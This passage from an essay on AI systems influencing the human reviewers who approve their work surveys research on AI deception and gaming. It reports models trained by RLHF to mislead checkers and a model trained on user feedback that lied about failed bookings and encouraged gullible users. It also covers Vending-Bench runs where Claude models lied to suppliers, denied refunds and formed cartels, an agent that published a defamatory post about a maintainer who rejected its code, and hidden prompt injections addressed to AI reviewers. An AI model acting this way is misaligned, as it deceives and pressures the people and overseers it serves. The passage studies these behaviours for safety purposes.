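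Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation more directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, the researchers counted eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to use such tactics, and still did in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

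The extra manipulation made no significant difference on policy, but it changed more people's minds about supplements. Whether manipulation works therefore depends on the setting. This matters for premise 3 because a planner would use manipulation only where it helps. The number of manipulative tactics also doesn't measure how much they affect people.

Knowing that an AI system is trying to influence you gives only limited protection. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, an AI system changed voters' views of presidential candidates even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), the voters knew it would try to persuade them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' views on policy by nearly 10 points, and labeling the messages as AI-written made no significant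 difference.

Information about the system's motives may work better than a label. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find an AI system less persuasive if they think it is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. A checker who knows that a system is scored on the signatures it gets might be similarly wary.

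### From voters to expert reviewers

Most of these experiments tested the political opinions of paid volunteers, who lost nothing if they were wrong. A checking engineer knows the subject, can repeat the calculations and may lose a licence over a mistake. Calculation can often settle whether a weld meets the design code, but not what someone should think about immigration. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. That suggests knowledge helps a little, but even the better-informed participants were members of the public, not professionals.

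In one respect, a reviewer is an easier target than a voter, because a signature takes effect at once and the persuasion only has to last until the reviewer signs. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the five to ten months after the conversation, so a campaign might have to keep talking to voters until election day.

The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

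The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the misleading citations may have appeared more often on harder questions. This AI system wasn't trying to convince anyone, but a planner that needed a signature could search for the source most likely to reassure the checker.

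Doctors may be more independent in their everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. Their clinical notes were almost impossible to tell apart from those of specialists who hadn't received one, which suggests they didn't simply copy the assessment. This is reassuring about routine use, but it doesn't show they would have noticed a serious error in the assessment.

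AI systems have sometimes misled their evaluators in experiments, but none of those experiments had a system try to win a professional's approval for faulty work. Researchers could test this by giving licensed engineers bridge designs with planted faults, each with a covering report by an AI system. For half of the engineers, the system would be scored on the report's accuracy, and for the other half, on whether the engineer signed off on the design. If the second group missed more of the faults, the difference would measure how much writing to win approval helps the system get faulty work past engineers.

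## When a planner gains by influencing a person

A system can gain from an engineer's signature only if the signature affects its score. Researchers check for this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what in a decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that several later papers build on.

### How the diagrams work

A square in the diagram marks a decision the system makes. A diamond marks utility, the score the system is trying to raise. Circles mark everything else that matters, including chance events and people's choices. An arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it makes that decision. Any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop.

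For the footbridge, the square is the design and covering report that the system submits. One circle is whether the bridge would work if built, and the other is whether the checking engineer approves it. The diamond is whether the bridge is built and works. Arrows run from the square to both circles because the system's choices affect both how sound the design is and how it looks to the engineer. Arrows also run from both circles to the diamond because the city gets a working bridge only if the design is sound and the engineer approves it. If the engineer can detect faults, there is also an arrow from soundness to approval.

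This diagram contains a route from the system's decision, through the engineer's decision, to the score:

$$\text{submission} \to \text{approval} \to \text{score}$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on the engineer's approval if and only if it contains such a route. The system has this incentive if it could change its expected score purely through its effect on the approval. Formally, let $X$ be the approval, $\mathcal{U}$ the total score and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ what the system knows when it decides. The incentive exists if, for every policy $\pi^*$ that gets the highest expected score, some decision $d$ gives

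$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right].$$

On the left, the engineer reacts as if the system had chosen $d$, while everything else stays as the best policy leaves it.

The test is most useful when it finds no route, because then no set of probabilities can create the incentive. If it finds a route, some probabilities would create the incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, if an engineer approves every design, the system gains nothing by influencing the engineer.

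The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and it works only if the diagram is right. It doesn't distinguish good influence from bad either, because a clear explanation and a misleading one both affect the engineer through the same arrow in the diagram.

One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts can change users' opinions, and therefore what they click on, so the system has an incentive to change opinions. It might, for instance, show upsetting posts because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system instead on the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made if their opinions had not changed. The system then gains nothing by changing opinions, provided the model's predictions don't already include the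 effect of earlier posts. A city could similarly score a bridge design on a model's prediction of what the engineer would say about the drawings alone, although the system proposing the design would then gain from any flaw in the model.

### Better design or better persuasion

Suppose the system has time either to improve the design or to write a more persuasive report. For simplicity, assume also that approval and soundness are independent, so that once the system has chosen, the engineer is no more likely to approve a sound bridge than a faulty one. The chance that the bridge is built and works is then the chance of approval multiplied by the chance that it would work.

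| What the system does | Chance of approval | Chance it would work | Built and works | Built and fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Improves the design | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Persuades the engineer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The planner does better by persuading a person than by improving the design, even though its goal gives no credit for a faulty bridge. Persuasion also nearly doubles the chance of a failed bridge compared with improving the design.

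Now suppose the city scores the system on an independent test of the design, carried out before the engineer sees it. If the test is accurate, the system scores 0.8 if it improves the design and 0.7 if it persuades the engineer or does neither. The engineer's approval no longer affects the score, so persuasion gains nothing. But the system also has no reason to help get the bridge built. And if a person carries out the test, the system may have an incentive to influence that person instead.

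The city could also keep the original score and find a more discerning engineer. If the better design raised this engineer's approval above about 0.79, improving the design would score higher than persuasion, because $0.79 \times 0.8$ is slightly more than 0.63. An engineer who is harder to persuade would also help, because persuasion has to raise approval above 0.8 to beat the better design in the table.

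Discernment matters even more if we drop the assumption of independence. Suppose, as in the transit example, that the engineer approves 95% of sound designs and 10% of faulty ones, and that persuasion raises the second figure to 60%. If the city scores whether the bridge is built and works, the system gets 0.665 if it does nothing, 0.76 if it improves the design, and still only 0.665 if it persuades the engineer, because the extra approvals all go to bridges that fail. If the city scores only the signature, the figures are 0.695, 0.78 and 0.845, so persuasion again scores highest. Whether the system gains more from persuasion or from improving the design therefore depends on what the city scores.

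Penalizing failure can make improving the design a better choice than influencing the engineer, but a system with enough time could do both. In the table, improving the design wins if the loss from a failed bridge is more than about 0.54 times the value of a working one, and the loss from a collapse would be far greater than that. With the better design, the planner still gains by raising approval from 0.7 to 0.9 unless the loss from failure is more than four times the value of success, and at that point the bridge isn't worth building. If the engineer can't tell sound designs from faulty ones, a planner that thinks its bridge is worth building will always gain from approval.

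### One signatory or several

Persuasion is so valuable in the table partly because one engineer decides. Suppose instead that a panel of three decides by majority, and that each member independently has a 0.6 chance of approving. One member's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time. If $\Delta p$ is how much persuasion raises one person's chance of approving, and $q$ is the chance that the bridge would work, the system gains

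$$\Delta p \times P(\text{that person's vote is decisive}) \times q .$$

With a single signatory, this is $0.3 \times 1 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. With the panel, persuading one member gains only about 0.10.

That protection disappears if all three read the same persuasive report. If the report raises each member's chance of approving to 0.9, the panel's chance rises from 0.65 to 0.97, a slightly larger increase than for the single engineer. A panel helps more if its members get their information separately, as the footbridge's checkers do.

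Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that giving a planner a goal that includes the engineer's welfare is weak protection against it misleading the engineer when only a few people can say no. If the planner adds up the welfare of 100,000 bridge users, harm to one engineer hardly changes the total. The argument assumes that misleading the engineer harms nobody else, which is false if the bridge then fails, and that the planner doesn't expect the engineer to correct any of its mistakes. Clark accepts that a planner that valued those corrections would have a reason to keep the engineer's check working, however many people used the bridge.

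### Leaving the person out of the calculation

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose changing how the system calculates its score. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an engineer's judgement could be another. The system's choices still affect the delicate part, but training gives it credit only for effects that don't pass through that part.

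To do this, the designers pick a default action and estimate how the person would have behaved if the system had taken it. They then score every action as if the person had behaved that way. For the footbridge, the default could be a plain factual report on the original design, which the engineer approves with probability 0.6. The system would then score doing neither at $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, improving the design at $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and persuasion at 0.42, so it would improve the design.

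Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent trained with the new objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. It can therefore respond to people's actions without having a reason to influence them.

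The designers need to know a lot for this to work. They have to decide which parts of the world are delicate and choose a sensible default. If the default were a blank submission, the engineer would never approve it and every design would score zero. They also have to estimate what the person would have done, without letting the system's actual choice affect the estimate. They could simulate the person under a trusted policy, use a rule for how the person normally changes, or assume the person stays the same. Experiments alone can't identify the required effects beyond a single step, so the estimate also depends on assumptions about how the world works.

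Finally, side effects have to be harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated news recommender in which people become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't stop it from changing them by accident.

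The method also removes useful incentives. If the engineer's reaction never affects the score, the system gains nothing from a clear drawing that helps the engineer find a fault. To block only misleading influence, the designers would first have to work out which effects on the engineer are misleading. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports a similar difficulty for systems that can change what people want. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each can either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

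### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the system learns as though it weren't there. A recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, but it may never learn to do this if its training is based only on the current click. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the system is scored the same way.

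In one experiment, researchers used a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses the program half a point in the current round but adds a full point in the next. The researchers trained the program to care only about the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Programs from large populations often cooperated. Each learner was still meant to care only about the current round, but the selection process could favour learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

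In the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed its users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

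A company could reveal a hidden incentive in the same way. It might score each footbridge design on an independent test, then keep the version of the system that gets the most designs approved. The path from a design to its score would not run through the engineer, but the path to the company's choice of version would. An analysis of incentives therefore has to cover how developers select systems as well as how they score them. *MONA* (2025), a training method discussed later, uses the same path test to show that its agents have no incentive to control later states.

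### An incentive is not a motive

Even if training reveals an incentive, the system may not adopt it as a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that researchers often confuse a system's reward with its goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin may strengthen its habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up, without giving it any interest in the reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main goal.

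On this view, a system rewarded when engineers sign off on its designs might learn to produce sound designs without ever thinking about the engineers. In that case, anyone who inferred its motives from a diagram of its training would be wrong.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a system which understands the world well can usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by just trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour such systems over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more likely if the reward often differs slightly from the intended task. For example, a system that learns from human ratings could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, whose position was closer to Turner's, argued that a system that comes to care about the task early on might avoid the experiences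 that would teach it to care about reward, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to combine these views. Training strengthens any motive that leads to rewarded behaviour, and many motives can. A system might want the reward itself, want power later and see reward as a way to get it, or have a mixture of narrow habits that happen to score well. What the system learned before reinforcement learning also matters, and training can't reward a trick that the system never tries. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that systems with different motives can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system might change its motives by reflecting on them.

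Turner's objection is a good reason not to infer a motive from a score, but it weakens premise 3 less than it might seem to. A system can influence engineers without wanting their signatures. If reassuring reports got more signatures in training, it may have learned to write reassuring reports. And if it came to care about working bridges instead of its reward, it would still need the engineer's approval to get one built. "Working bridges" would replace the training score in the diamond, but the route through the engineer would remain. That route would disappear only if the system cared about nothing but sound designs on paper.

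### Testing for motives

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, suggest a way to find out what a system is trying to achieve. If it acts to bring about an outcome, it should change its behaviour when that outcome is going to happen anyway. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow without water. Ward and colleagues proved that a system can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a route from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. Researchers can therefore use the diagram to identify possible intentions, then test for the ones the system actually has.

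In one test, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was told to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept going if the user had suggested an apple. By this test, it was trying to get the user to say "banana" in particular.

The test can also give silly results. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably just made the request look more suspicious, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. For the footbridge, researchers could tell a system that the engineer has already signed and see whether its report becomes more candid about weak points. They would have to check that the system believed them and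 wasn't reacting to some other part of the message.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid that problem by changing what a model believes before the test. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader, the automated program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. If the copies' behavior then differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model is responding to what it believes the grader rewards.

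The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capability training, without safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, the model also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences as training went on, even on trivial choices such as quotation marks.

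This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, at least on these tasks. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Turner, because the method doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that follows the grader as a means to some other end. The difference may not matter much to an engineer deciding whether to trust a report. But the grader in these experiments was a program, and a model that has learned to satisfy a program might not treat a person's approval the same way.

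## What AI systems have done when people stood between them and success

Training a model to win approval can make people worse at judging its work, at least under some conditions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Collecting ratings is slow, so developers usually score the model's answers with a program that imitates the raters.

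### Training for approval

In one of the experiments, a small model wrote programs to solve coding puzzles. The researchers had noticed that people check such programs with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgements. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

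Two further experiments used questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The experiments differed in the program that scored the model. One program imitated people who had judged answers to similar questions, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
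|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Stories, task-specific scoring | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general scoring | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training rarely made the model's answers more correct. The students rejected about 70% of the faulty programs it wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on each of the later ones.

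The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. When answering questions about the stories, the model sometimes invented statistics to support a wrong answer.

The coding model misled the students because their checks resembled the tests it had been rewarded for passing. It could do this without encountering the students in training or having any information about them. When a model was trained on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

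The story experiments are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiments' code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. In more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The scoring program wasn't given the story, so it couldn't have rewarded the model for being right.

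When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-scoring version with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human reviewers or rerun the other two experiments, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the coding puzzles. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human reviewers often lack information too. Repeating all three experiments with complete inputs and human reviewers would show how much of the effect remains.

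The flaw may still be informative, because a system can face a problem it has no way to solve. The footbridge's planner can't design sound foundations without a survey of the ground, but it can still write a report that makes its foundations look sound. This doesn't always happen. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories, it learned little, but its score no longer rose while its accuracy fell.

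### Training on users' feedback

Micah Carroll, who advised on that critique, had also co-led the experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024). The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one scenario, the model had to book something for the user, such as a flight, with a booking tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

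Another scenario resembled therapy. Users described urges such as drug use, and the researchers made some of them gullible and likely to reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Anyone checking a random sample of its conversations could easily miss this. The chance that 50 conversations include none with a gullible user is

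$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\% .$$

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers mixed safety examples into the training, the model did better on those tests but kept encouraging the gullible users. They also used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the first model then stopped lying but did more to steer users away from booking.

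The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the researchers had designed them to. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a weakness in a few people, but not how many real people have that weakness. Collecting feedback from real users would show how many do, but it could harm them. OpenAI accidentally produced a milder version of the problem with an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. It withdrew the update in April 2025 and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

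Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them. A signatory such as the footbridge's checking engineer is more exposed, because the planner would have the engineer's name and might have years of their decisions to study.

The researchers also asked the therapy model to write down its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Asking a system why it wrote a reassuring report may therefore reveal little about what training rewarded.

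### Orders to make money

In other experiments, researchers give a finished model a goal and watch how it treats the people in its way. The best known is Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs. According to TechFeed, a model in the current version starts with $500, runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. It must negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that some suppliers are adversarial and that customers demand refunds.

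The wording of the goal matters here. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, the instruction was "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

Claude Opus 4.6 took this literally. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it finished the year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. It promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount.

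In a version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that the model also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied doing so.

The instruction could also explain this behavior, since "whatever it takes" sounds like permission to cheat, but models have behaved very differently in the same benchmark. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account came from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

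Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model joined fewer cartels, and that the testers found no case of the deceptive or power-seeking tactics its predecessors had used. The model also made less money. Such tactics returned in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, where Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

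Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described it as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Yet TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in Andon Labs' tests, the model invented quotes from competitors and broke 11 truces with rival models, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi broke one. Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed price floors.

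These results suggest that the instruction allows dishonesty without forcing it, and that a model's training makes a large difference. They don't show whether dishonesty raises earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, but it may also have been worse at business. In the Arena round of 24 July, Opus 5 broke more truces but still came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. A better test would give one model the same business under several instructions, such as "make a profit" and "make a profit without deceiving anyone", and compare its conduct and earnings.

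In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the real office shop that ended up with unsold tungsten cubes. Anthropic gave it a milder instruction, which *Project Vend* describes as generating profits by stocking popular products. The model let customers talk it into discounts rather than cheating them. But it was an older model, and its customers were real people who enjoyed teasing it, so we can't attribute the difference to the instruction alone.

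The models may also be imitating people. Human buyers often bluff about other offers, and the models learned from human writing about business. Researchers could check this by telling a model that nothing it says will change a supplier's price. If the model still invents a rival quote, it is probably following a habit, but if it stops, it was more likely lying to get a lower price. Both would be bad for the supplier, though a habit would be easier to predict.

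A third possibility is that the models treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair, as it is in poker. Højmark's method of training copies of a model on documents that give them different beliefs would test this better than telling a model that the business is real, because the model might not believe what it is told.

### Papers and peer review

An AI system that does science has to get its papers past reviewers. In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that a paper by its AI system had scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

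Two of the three papers Sakana submitted fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful one before publication, as arranged in advance, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The successful paper reported that an idea hadn't worked, which suited a workshop on negative results. It contained some citation errors, but there was no sign that the system had tried to mislead anyone. The case shows that an AI system can get through human review with passable work, so it is weak evidence for premise 3. Sakana's staff had also picked which papers to submit, so people helped predict what reviewers would like.

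*BadScientist* (2025) tested deliberate deception by having an AI agent write papers with invented results and no real experiments, which other AI models then reviewed. The reviewers accepted many of the papers, and they often noticed signs of fabrication but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. In terms of the earlier formula for a gate, detection ($d$) worked better than refusal ($f$).

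The agent invented results because its designers told it to, so the study is weak evidence of what a research agent would do unprompted. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment suggested earlier for bridge reports, giving agents real experiments that sometimes fail and scoring the agents on either acceptance or accuracy.

People have also tried to influence AI systems. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters that a person would overlook but a program would read. A typical instruction was to give only a positive review.

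One of the authors defended this as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI against the rules. An author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could ask the AI to include an odd but harmless phrase. An instruction to praise the paper catches a reviewer only if someone notices it, and it benefits the author if nobody does. The human authors had the same incentive as a planner that needs a signature. Replacing a conference's reviewers with AI would only change whom they try to influence.

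### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on him. Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh described the incident in a series of blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

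The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up AI agents on their own computers to work with little supervision. On 10 February it offered Matplotlib a small change that replaced one function with faster alternatives. In *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent says it first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. An automated check failed almost immediately because the alternatives treat some kinds of data differently. The agent then limited the change to cases where it was safe, as a copy of the request on Longterm Wiki shows.

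Shambaugh closed the request. A user of the forum Lemmy quoted his comment, which said that the contributor was an AI agent and the task was for people. Matplotlib was receiving a lot of poor AI-written code, and its policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh says he spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to make the change himself.

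About half an hour later, the agent published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. The post accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. The agent then linked to the post under the closed request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A second post included "Research is weaponizable" in a list of lessons from the dispute.

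The attack didn't get the code accepted. The agent's comment drew 245 thumbs-down reactions and seven thumbs-up, and the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having. The post did persuade some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

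### Who was responsible for the attack?

The person who set up the agent came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reprints the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running for another six days.

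The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not "stand down" if it was right, and not be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had first appeared.

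Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent's activity fits the first explanation. Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator is anonymous, nobody has seen the full record of messages, and the personality file could be incomplete or invented. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but notes that its owner could easily have told it to.

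The timing of an agent's posts can help separate these explanations. Li (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where many posts that seemed to show agents rebelling against people turned out to have human influence behind them. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals too. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

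$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those gaps. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, which was 15.3% of the active ones, and those above 1 as influenced by people, which was 54.8%.

The method would be less reliable for MJ Rathbun, because much of its activity responded to comments from people. When Shambaugh plotted that activity by time of day, he thought the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were online. Regular timing also doesn't rule out a human instruction, since an operator could send a single message telling an agent to retaliate, and the agent could do so without changing the timing of its activity.

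The operator's messages and the edit history of the personality file would be much better evidence. Researchers could also recreate the situation by giving many copies of the agent the same file and the same rejection, then counting how many publish an attack. Repeating the test without the line about not standing down would show how much that instruction contributed.

Even if nobody directed the attack, the agent may have been imitating the many angry posts online by programmers whose work a project has turned down, rather than trying to get its code accepted. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to bully its way into the software. Ward and colleagues' test for intentions could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would tell some copies of the agent, before they respond, that another maintainer has already accepted the change, and see whether they still publish an attack.

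### When systems take no for an answer

Dramatic cases like this one give a poor idea of how often AI systems put pressure on people. Shambaugh describes closing the request as routine, and maintainers reject a lot of AI-written code without having a blog post written about them. Nobody has counted how many agents accept a refusal, so the Matplotlib case shows that such an attack is possible but not how likely it is. Tests are easier to interpret because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. In Vending-Bench, for example, the testers didn't catch Opus 4.8 lying to anyone.

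MJ Rathbun also accepted one refusal. When the automated check rejected its first attempt for a technical reason, the agent worked out what was wrong and corrected the code. Shambaugh refused the change because the contributor wasn't human, and no improvement to the code could alter that. An agent that only wanted to fix bugs could have moved on to one of many other projects, but if it wanted this particular change accepted, its only remaining option was to try to influence the maintainer.

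## When a human handoff stops an AI's steering and when it does not

Shambaugh's refusal kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib, but the agent went on trying to change the outcome. Premise 4, that handing work to a person doesn't stop a planner from steering, is true of some handoffs and false of others, depending on what selects the work that the AI hands over.

### The condition for a firebreak

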